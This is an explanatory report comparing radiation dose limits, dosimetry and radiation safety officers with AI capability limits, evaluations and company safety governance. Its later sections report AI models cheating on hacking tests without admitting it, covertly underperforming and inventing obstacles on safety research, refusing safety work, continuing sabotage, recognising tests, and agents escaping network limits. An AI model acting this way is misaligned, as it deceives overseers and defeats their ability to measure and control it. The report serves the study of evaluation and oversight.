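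These figures describe the outcome a limit should prevent. The radiation equivalent would be a rule that a power station must not cause more than 50 cancers, which would not help an officer decide whether to send someone into a room. The officer can estimate harm in advance by multiplying a dose by a risk coefficient, but nobody has a coefficient that converts a property of an AI model into expected deaths. SB 53 also leaves open how probable a risk must be to count as "material", so two honest assessors could disagree about the same model, and an outsider has nothing to measure until people get hurt.

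This definition also doesn't add together harms from separate incidents. A thousand thefts of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, but none would reach the threshold alone. Radiation law does add together small exposures, even when they cause no visible injury. The single-incident rule also gives companies a reason to describe connected events as separate, although they would have to persuade the authorities.

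### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds based on what a model can do. For instance, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold in biology at the ability to give a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A model that reached this threshold needed stronger safeguards before release. Capabilities are more closely connected to harm than anything else a company can test before an accident, because each threshold describes a way people could get hurt.

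Even the company may struggle to tell whether its model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though it hadn't confirmed this. No company can run the decisive experiment, which would be to see whether novices could build a weapon with the model's help, so evaluators rely on substitutes such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. An outsider who wanted to repeat the assessment would need a lot of time and a version of the model without safeguards.

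This also makes the thresholds easy to game. A company that wants a low result can make a model look safer by trying less hard to draw out its abilities. It could also rewrite the threshold, since the framework is its own document. Capabilities also can't be usefully added together. A user who combines two models that are each below the threshold may be able to do more than either model allows, and no formula predicts when that will happen.

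### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a number that could serve as a limit in the full sense, one that developers would promise not to cross. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing companies' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. The calculation starts with the probability (p) that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over all N tokens:

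loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. The test applies to a model after pretraining, when it learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results.

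Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

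Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for sharing its data and published Anthropic's in return. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that loss does not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

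| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

A perplexity limit could still be useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that when perplexity stayed the same, reasoning models with downloadable weights gained capability about half as fast as the best such models did overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If this applied to the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would apply, especially if a cap pushed companies to focus entirely on the later stages of training.

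Kaplan's second objection is that the measure would be very easy to game. A company could change its training so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌",Anthropic回应:只盯一个指标不够* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors could catch this by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities. Subtler cases would be harder to judge, since companies also have honest reasons to change how they train a model or divide text into tokens.

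Radiation dose limits are also easy to cheat, as the lead plates used to shield dosimeters at Fukushima showed. But inspectors can compare a suspicious badge with other readings from the same room, and auditors enforcing a perplexity limit would need similar ways to cross-check a company's figure.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of unused advances that a company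 could apply all at once when the limit loosened, or that others could steal in the meantime.

So far, outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal explains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in tokens and training data affect the score. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve much of this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text. The third party would need access to the pretrained models, which companies don't usually release. Perplexity also isn't additive, because ten thousand copies of a model working together have the same perplexity as one copy.

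Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people would notice blatant gaming and could then improve the standard. Kaplan would rather track several measures together: the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a fixed waiting period, which requires no measure of capability. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

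### Setting limits before understanding the risk

Supporters of an AI limit can reply that radiation protection didn't wait for good evidence either. Mutscheller had only a few healthy operators to go on, and no cancer statistics. When the American committee discussed radium in 1941, the physicist Robley Evans asked its members whether they would be comfortable with a tenth of a microgram in the bodies of their own wives or daughters. They said yes, and that became the limit. Later committees tightened the early X-ray limits as evidence accumulated, and scientists still disagree about low doses. An AI limit could likewise begin as an informed guess.

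This is a good answer to anyone who wants to know the exact risk before setting a limit, but it doesn't solve the problem of what to count. Radiologists had agreed on the roentgen six years before they set their first limits, and burns had already shown them that they were limiting the right thing. A given dose of X-rays also does the same damage now as it did in 1934, so each committee that lowered the limit could be confident that it was reducing the risk.

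The AI measures aren't stable in this way. As algorithms improve, the same number of FLOPs produces a more capable model, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Regulators would have to keep tightening an AI limit to hold the permitted capability steady. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 in 2025. IT之家 reports that by June 2026 Anthropic was recommending a threshold one-tenth as high.

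## Dosimetry and the measurement of AI systems

A dose limit is useful only if someone can find out how much radiation each worker has received. Most employers do this with a small plastic badge, which they send to a laboratory.

### Following a badge

eCFR's *Surveys and Monitoring*, part of the online text of the US federal rules, requires employers to monitor any adult likely to receive more than a tenth of a legal limit in a year from radiation outside the body. For the whole-body limit of 50 mSv, that means 5 mSv. The threshold is 1 mSv a year for workers under 18, and 1 mSv over the whole pregnancy for women who have declared it. Anyone who enters a high-radiation area must also be monitored, whatever dose they expect. A badge can't measure radioactive material that a worker has breathed in or swallowed, so the employer must assess that dose separately.

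The oldest badges contain photographic film, which radiation darkens. A thermoluminescent badge contains a crystal, often lithium fluoride. Radiation knocks electrons loose in the crystal, and some of them get stuck at flaws in its structure. When a technician heats the crystal, these electrons escape and give off light, and the amount of light shows the dose. An optically stimulated badge works the same way, but with laser light instead of heat.

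A hospital technologist might wear an optically stimulated badge for a month before the hospital posts it to a laboratory. LANDAUER's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a badge supplier's guide, explains how the laboratory measures the dose. The badge holds a thin strip of aluminium oxide behind four filters. The laboratory shines a laser on the strip, which glows in proportion to the dose. Each filter stops some kinds of radiation better than others, so the laboratory can compare the glow behind different filters to tell beta particles from X-rays and gamma rays, and calculate separate doses for the skin and the deeper body.

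The laboratory can read the strip again to confirm a result, and does so automatically above 5 mSv. For some types of radiation it also takes an image of the strip. A sharp shadow of the filters suggests the badge lay still near a source, while a blurred one suggests somebody was wearing it.

LANDAUER posts its report online within five working days of receiving the badges. It alerts the employer if a worker's dose exceeds 20 per cent of a limit in one wearing period, or 50 per cent in the year so far. Reports from another supplier, Radiation Detection Company, include running totals for the quarter, the year and the worker's lifetime, and list any dose below 0.1 mSv as "ND".

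Workers get their results from their employer, which owns the account. Federal rules let workers see their own records and require the employer to give them an annual report if their dose exceeds 1 mSv or if they ask for one. An employer that finds a worker has exceeded a limit must report it to the NRC in writing within 30 days. Nuclear power stations and some other licensees also send the NRC every monitored worker's dose each year.

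Heat can make radiation badges read low. *Debunking Myths and Urban Legends in Ionizing Radiation Dosimetry* (Passmore, 2026) reports tests that kept badge materials at 94 °C for a day to imitate a badge left in a hot car. Two days later, beryllium oxide read 4 per cent low and aluminium oxide 89 per cent low. The tests were hotter than the 71 °C that Passmore gives as the maximum for a car, and both materials had passed a standard test of a week at 50 °C. Passmore is president of Radiation Detection Company, which competes with LANDAUER.

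Even a perfect reading may need a convention to turn it into a dose. Hospital staff who work close to an X-ray beam often wear lead aprons, which leave the head and arms exposed. LANDAUER offers one formula for staff with a badge under the apron and another at the collar, and a second formula for staff with only the collar badge:

two badges: dose = 1.5 × waist reading + 0.04 × collar reading

one badge: dose = 0.30 × collar reading

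If the waist badge reads 0.2 mSv and the collar badge 4 mSv, the first formula gives 0.46 mSv and the second gives 1.2 mSv. The site's radiation safety officer decides which formula applies, so two people working from the same badges will get the same answer.

### Testing the laboratories

Badge laboratories used to be much less reliable. In 1977 the University of Michigan began a series of trials in which about 70 volunteer laboratories measured doses that the university already knew. *Performance testing of personnel-dosimetry services* reports that 48 per cent of them passed the first round, 62 per cent the second and 75 per cent the third, after adjustments for a change in the standard. Even in the third round, the reported dose was wrong by more than 50 per cent for about one badge in nine.

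In 1984 NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program began accrediting badge laboratories at the NRC's request. Despite the program's name, NRC licensees must use an accredited laboratory for most whole-body badges. The laboratory must also be approved for the type of radiation the worker is likely to encounter. The Energy Department has accredited the laboratories that serve its own sites since 1986, but that accreditation does not satisfy the NRC's rule, according to the NRC's *Question 210*.

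*Ionizing Radiation Dosimetry* (Ho, 2019) describes how NIST accredits a dosimetry laboratory. An assessor reviews the laboratory's procedures, then typically spends three days there interviewing staff and watching them process badges. The assessor may pick a badge and trace it from arrival to final report.

The laboratory must also pass a proficiency test before accreditation and every two years afterwards. For each badge model and each category of radiation, it sends 15 badges to a testing laboratory, in three batches of five, a month apart. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory does this testing, according to NIST's *Ionizing Radiation Dosimetry LAP* (2013). The testing laboratory gives each badge a known dose and returns it, and the applicant has 30 days to report the dose it reads from the badge. DOE's *Department of Energy Laboratory Accreditation Program for Personnel Dosimetry* (2025)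 specifies that, in the department's version of the test, applicants don't learn the true doses until they have reported all three batches.

The pass mark takes account of two kinds of error. A laboratory may read consistently high or low, which is bias, or its readings may scatter. For each badge, the tester calculates the error as a fraction of the true dose:

P = (reported dose − true dose) / true dose

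The bias, B, is the average of these errors, and the spread, S, is their standard deviation. The laboratory passes if

B² + S² ≤ L²

*Results of the performance test for quality assessment of personal radiation dosimetry* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the tolerance, L, as 0.30 for ordinary doses and 0.24 for high doses in an accident.

To take a small example, suppose five badges each receive 10 mSv and the laboratory reports 11, 10.5, 12, 9.5 and 11.5 mSv. The errors are 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, −0.05 and 0.15, so B is 0.09 and S is about 0.096:

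0.09² + 0.096² ≈ 0.017

This is well below the permitted 0.09 (0.30 squared), so the laboratory passes. A laboratory that read 25 per cent high on average would pass with a spread of 10 per cent (a total of 0.0725) but fail with a spread of 20 per cent (0.1025).

The draft standard of the 1970s was stricter about spread. *Performance Testing of Personnel Dosimetry Services* (Plato and Hudson, 1980) gives the rule: bias plus twice the spread could not exceed a tolerance, which was 0.30 for the easiest categories. The laboratory in the example would have scored 0.28 and only just passed.

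A laboratory that fails must retake the test. If it does not pass within six months, NIST removes that badge and type of radiation from its accreditation. Ho warns that a pass after several attempts may not be enough.

Feng and colleagues used the same formula to test all eight badge services in Taiwan. They picked 28 badges at random from each service, and a national standards laboratory irradiated 24 of each 28. All eight services passed. The average error was 6 per cent for accident doses and about 10 per cent for ordinary ones, and individual readings ranged from 10 per cent too low to 29 per cent too high. Some services were significantly more accurate than others, but the age of the badges made no significant difference.

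The ordinary doses in the Taiwanese test were 30 mSv, far more than most workers get in a year. Smaller doses are harder to measure, so international guidance allows larger relative errors for them. The formula that Feng and colleagues quote allows a laboratory to report a true dose of 1 mSv as anything from about 0.44 to 1.71 mSv. At large doses the permitted range narrows to between two-thirds and one and a half times the true value.

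With that allowance, two competent laboratories will report nearly the same dose for the same exposure. A manager therefore can't simply switch laboratories to get a lower reading, and a worker who changes jobs can carry a dose record to the next employer.

DOE states that its accreditation scheme doesn't assess whether a programme measures doses accurately in real workplaces, where radiation may arrive from odd angles or in mixtures that no test included. Because the laboratories send in the badges themselves, they also know they are being tested and could give those badges special care. Ho's handbook therefore requires them to show an assessor that they process test badges and customers' badges in the same way. During the Michigan trials, Plato and Hudson tested seven large commercial laboratories blind, with 1,680 badges. DOE still requires sites that send their badges to outside suppliers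 to check those suppliers with blind audits.

### How evaluators test an AI model

To measure a dangerous capability, an evaluator chooses tasks that stand in for the harm, decides what instructions and software tools to give the model, runs it several times on each task and scores the results. Each of these decisions can change the score.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models' hacking ability in this way. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task used by AISI. In "capture the flag" challenges, a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The harder tasks are simulated attacks on whole networks, which take many steps. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. The model completed one network six times in ten attempts and the other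 three times in ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

These results leave a lot of uncertainty about the model's usual success rate. With six successes in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. With three, it runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. An attacker may not care about the usual rate, though, since one success can be enough. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give:

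1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

An evaluator could report the same ability as 30 per cent or 97 per cent, depending on how many attempts they assume an attacker would make.

In a safeguard evaluation, the evaluator attacks the protections around a model and records how often attacks succeed, or how long it takes to find one that does. The result depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard. If a skilled team finds no successful attack in three weeks, it has shown that the safeguard is hard to break in that time, but a better team, or the same team with another month, might still break it.

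Other evaluations test what a model chooses to do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do the work. AISI later tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively did so in 7 per cent of cases, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advises caution about these figures, partly because the tests covered a limited range of bad behaviour.

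### How much the scores vary

Trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of test questions, such as spacing and punctuation. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an open model, varied by as much as 76 percentage points. That model is long out of date, and today's best models are much more consistent on easy questions.

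AI models still make occasional mistakes, which an ordinary test can hide. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and close variants. A small error rate could explain a drop of this size, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get five tries in a row right only 86 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

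Which of these figures matters depends on the purpose. Someone assessing how much a model could help with weapons needs to know the best it can do, while someone testing a safeguard needs to know how often it fails, since a filter that stops 97 per cent of dangerous requests lets through 30 in every thousand. Dosimetry reports avoid this ambiguity because the profession has agreed on which quantity to report.

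A model's score also depends on the evaluator's effort, so a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator gave up early. This is less of a problem with radiation badges. A careless technician can spoil a reading, but once the laboratory has calibrated its equipment, more effort doesn't keep raising the measured dose.

A score can also be too high because the model cheated. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, models cheated throughout a set of AISI's hacking tests, and cheating also badly compromised METR's investigation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models rarely admitted to it. AISI searched for cheating with an automated monitor, which it improved several times and checked against examples that people had found. It still treats the rates it detected as minimums because the monitor may have missed some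 cases.

In one of these hacking tests, AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which triggered a security alert. Without the alert, an evaluator would have learned very little about what the model had done from its score of zero.

### When a model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that models increasingly recognise evaluations. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for bad behaviour, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

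This figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. It might have done the same thing anyway, or it might have similar suspicions during ordinary work. To find out, an evaluator could compare its behaviour in conversations where it did and didn't suspect a test. But at a rate of 96 per cent, 500 test conversations would include only 20 without that suspicion, and those 20 might differ from the rest in other ways. If the model misbehaved in one conversation in a hundred, the evaluator would probably see no misbehaviour in those 20.

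Badge laboratories pose a similar problem, since their staff may take more care when they know a badge is a test. A blind audit solves this by hiding the test badge among ordinary ones. An AI test is harder to hide because the task itself, such as a request to help with a weapon or a chance to sabotage a colleague's work, may look suspicious. Evaluators can build more realistic scenarios or study records of real use, but those records may include few of the rare, dangerous situations that interest them most.

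OpenAI found that a model's performance can depend on how a task is described. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), the company reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. Researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. It completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when they described the work as AI capabilities research, and about 10 per cent when they described it as safety research. The model did not disclose its underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

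In the terms of the badge test, if 16 per cent were the true value, the error would be:

(10 − 16) / 16 = −0.375

A badge laboratory with a bias that large would fail even if its readings had no scatter. The two scores here, however, measure what the model did under two descriptions of the work, and neither is the true one. An evaluator who used only the safety version would have underestimated the model's coding ability by more than a third.

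OpenAI links the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause. It says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. An evaluator can record a refusal, but covert underperformance is worse for measurement because it looks like inability.

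The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap on the same comparison. An evaluator who had validated a test on that model could then have used the test on GPT-6 Astra without realising that the results no longer meant the same thing. Dosimetry doesn't have this problem, because aluminium oxide glows under a laser in the same way whatever the technologist was doing when the radiation reached it.

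### Tests with a known answer

The proficiency test for badges works because the testing laboratory knows the true dose. AI researchers can create a similar test by giving a model a hidden flaw and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. They gave four teams three days to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The exercise resembles a blind proficiency test, but it included only one model, which was flawed, so nobody could calculate how often the teams would succeed in general or how often they would report a problem in a sound model.

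In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI researchers tested whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones did. Some additional training did bring out the hidden abilities, which suggests that evaluators need more access to a model than the ability to send it questions.

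Both exercises used flaws that researchers had planted. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find or leave different traces. Badge testing has a milder form of this weakness. Laboratory radiation is simpler than the mixture in a workplace, but the badge measures the same quantity in both settings.

AI safety institutes have also begun to compare their methods on the same model. In a pilot exercise in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The exercise was close to an inter-laboratory comparison, but no equivalent of the Pacific Northwest laboratory could supply the correct score. If all three institutes had made the same mistake, the comparison would not have revealed it.

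Shared software could remove some needless differences. AISI offers a free evaluation toolkit called Inspect. In May 2026 it agreed to work with Australia's institute on good evaluation practice, and in June it released more of the software behind its own tests. Two evaluators who run the same test with the same settings should get scores that differ only by chance. That would make their work repeatable, though the test could still be a poor guide to what the model does in the world.

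A testing body could run a proficiency scheme for evaluators by keeping a private collection of models, some with planted abilities or flaws and some without, and sending them to evaluators under code names. It could publish how many flaws each evaluator found and how many false alarms each one raised. The body would have to keep replacing the models, because details of them would leak and because skill at examining last year's models may not carry over to this year's. Laboratories have a similar problem with the cobalt-60 sources they use to test badges, which weaken by about an eighth each year, but physicists know the rate and can correct for it.

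## The radiation safety officer and a counterpart at AI companies

At an American hospital, the radiation safety officer is usually the person who acts on a high badge reading. The officer is a qualified person named on the hospital's licence and doesn't hold a personal one, so the regulator deals first with the hospital when something goes wrong.

### How a hospital appoints its officer

The rules are most detailed for medical uses of radioactive material. The NRC's *§ 35.24 Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires a hospital's management to appoint a radiation safety officer and put the officer's authority and duties in writing. The officer must agree in writing to be responsible for carrying out the radiation protection programme. The NRC's *§ 35.2024 Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs* requires both sides to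 sign and the hospital to keep the documents for as long as it has the licence.

Management must give the officer enough "authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to find safety problems, start or recommend corrections, stop unsafe operations, and check that the corrections happen. Suppose an officer finds contamination in a treatment room and closes it for the afternoon. The department head may be furious about the cancelled appointments, but can't easily claim that the officer had no right to close the room, because the hospital's management granted that right in a signed document.

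The officer can delegate tasks to an associate but keeps the authority and responsibility. If the officer is away, a qualified substitute can fill in for up to 60 days a year. A hospital with several of the more hazardous types of use must also have a radiation safety committee. Its members include the officer, a nurse, a doctor or other approved user for each type of use, and a manager who is neither an approved user nor the officer. The rule doesn't specify who prevails if the committee and the officer disagree.

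Outside medicine, the federal rules specify less about the officer's powers. The Health Physics Society's *What are the qualifications for a radiation safety officer (RSO)?* quotes a rule for the broadest type of research licence that requires a qualified officer who is "available for advice and assistance". However, it also quotes NRC guidance for smaller research licences, under which the officer needs independent authority to stop operations he or she considers unsafe.

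### Three ways to qualify

A would-be officer can't apply to the regulator alone. The NRC's *Authorized Individuals* explains that candidates give evidence of their training and experience to their management, and the hospital then applies to have them approved. Federal rules offer three main routes:

1. The candidate holds a certificate from a board that the NRC or a state regulator recognises.
2. The candidate has 200 hours of classroom and laboratory training and a year of full-time supervised experience. An experienced officer must also state in writing that the candidate can do the job independently.
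3. The candidate already has a related approved role, such as medical physicist or authorised user of radioactive material, and has experience of the relevant safety work.

On every route, the candidate also needs training in how that site uses radiation. An expert on diagnostic scans would need more training before overseeing a machine that moves a strong radioactive source in and out of patients.

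The first route makes a voluntary certificate useful in law, but the boards struggled to gain the recognition it requires. In 2002 the NRC changed its criteria for recognising them. The NRC's *Medical Use of Byproduct Material* (2005) reports that when the boards applied, only one met the new criteria, a nuclear cardiology board that had designed its programme around the new rule. The others did not meet the requirements for supervised work experience and a written statement from a supervisor. The American Academy of Health Physics (2003) complained that none of the certification programmes alone would now qualify anyone as a radiation safety officer.

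The American Board of Health Physics had petitioned the NRC about the problem in 2001. It later joined three other boards in arguing that their certificates were sufficient proof of competence, according to Pryor and Googins in *10 CFR Part 35 Requirements for Training and Qualification of RSOs*. The NRC revised its criteria in March 2005 and required every board to apply, including those it had already recognised. It now accepts certificates that the American Board of Health Physics has issued since January 2005.

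A hospital can still appoint an officer without a certificate, but it then has to document the candidate's training and experience in more detail. A certificate saves this work only if the regulator recognises it. The regulator does not recognise certificates that the American Board of Radiology has issued since the end of 2023, so a physicist who holds one must qualify in another way.

A certificate for AI evaluators would have no comparable legal use unless a law required companies to appoint someone with specified qualifications. A certifying board could then offer its examination as one way to meet those qualifications.

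### Retaliation and deliberate misconduct

An officer with signed authority may still worry about being fired for using it. Federal law forbids licensees from firing or otherwise punishing employees for reporting a possible violation to their employer or the NRC, or for refusing to take part in one. The law protects technologists as well as the officer.

An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate them and pay lost wages and damages. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The NRC can separately fine the licensee or suspend its licence, but it can't order reinstatement.

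The NRC also adopted a rule in 1991 against deliberate misconduct by individuals. Nobody working for a licensee may knowingly cause it to break the rules, or knowingly give it or the NRC false information about something important. The NRC can ban offenders from licensed work, often for several years. The rule applies to managers too, so an officer who is ordered to falsify a survey has good reason to refuse, and the manager has good reason to listen, because both would be risking their careers.

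These rules don't always work. Tetra Tech EC, an engineering company, had contracts worth more than $250 million to clean up radioactive contamination at Hunters Point, a former naval shipyard in San Francisco. Bert Bowers represented the company's radiation safety officer at the site. He alleged in a lawsuit that managers removed him from the post in 2011 because he raised concerns about safety violations. Two of the company's supervisors later pleaded guilty to falsifying records after clean soil replaced samples from areas that might be contaminated. Each was sentenced in 2018 to eight months in prison. The company blamed a few rogue employees.

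The convictions concerned the soil samples, so they don't establish why Bowers lost his post. But they do show that formally having a safety officer, and a federal ban on lying, had not prevented the records from being falsified. The NRC proposed a $7,000 fine for the falsified samples, which was trivial compared with the value of the contracts.

### The adviser and the supervisor in Europe

European Union law divides the American officer's work into two roles, which the same person can hold. A radiation protection expert advises the company on matters such as the design of a new facility, and a national authority must recognise the expert's competence. A radiation protection officer supervises the daily work or carries out the protective measures, and reports directly to the company.

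Britain has a similar division. An employer that works with radiation must usually consult a radiation protection adviser, who needs the five-year certificate of competence. Many advisers are consultants who serve several sites. The employer also appoints radiation protection supervisors, usually from its own staff, to make sure colleagues follow the local rules. Supervisors need suitable training but not the certificate. The employer remains legally responsible even if it follows bad advice.

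An adviser with twenty clients can risk offending one of them, unlike an employee who depends on one salary. But the adviser may visit only occasionally, and British regulations do not give advisers the power to stop work. The supervisor is there every day and may notice a problem within minutes, but is often a junior member of staff with other duties.

Germany gives its radiation protection officers much stronger protection from their employers. An employer can dismiss an officer from the company only for reasons serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and this protection continues for a year after the officer leaves the post. Management can reject an officer's proposal for fixing a safety defect, but it must explain its refusal in writing and send copies to the regulator and the works council.

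### Who can stop a training run or a release

The closest equivalent at an AI company to closing a treatment room is stopping a training run or holding back a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development and arrangements for internal and external oversight as recurring features of developers' policies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they govern such decisions, but lets the developers choose who makes them.

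Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models agree to make at least one senior executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management. That executive must not also run the research or product work that could create the risk. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act.

Anthropic has the closest match to a radiation safety officer, at least in title. Its first safety policy, in 2023, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the officer responsible for carrying out the policy, including approving relevant decisions to develop or release models, checking major contracts and receiving reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and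 what the company should do next. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve the risk report.

The policy does not set qualifications for the officer or conditions for removing one. In October 2024 the post passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan, both co-founders of the company. A co-founder is harder to ignore or dismiss than a hospital employee. But Kaplan is also the chief science officer, so he was helping to build the models he had to judge, and a co-founder usually has a large financial stake in the company's success. Under the European code's rule about conflicting duties, a company would have to give the monitoring role to someone else.

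The officer's task also changed in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. An officer could point to that written condition for stopping. The February 2026 version is more flexible, because Anthropic feared that if a careful company paused alone, careless ones would take the lead. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In most circumstances, though, the officer now has to persuade others that the risk justifies a pause, without a fixed limit to cite.

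In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that among the most important commitments in the policy are the points at which the officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can say no. But he adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust. Quiet changes are harder because the board must approve revisions after consulting the trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect.

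OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the advisory role to a Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group is therefore closer to a British adviser than to an American officer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies and doesn't name an officer with the power to enforce that commitment.

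Authority over training runs is more spread out than a radiation safety officer's authority. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The most serious monitoring alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is a sensible default because it requires people to stop when they are unsure. It also spares a single employee from having to halt an expensive run on a hunch.

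The following month, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. That is five times the 30-minute allowance, though this alert may not have had the highest priority. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

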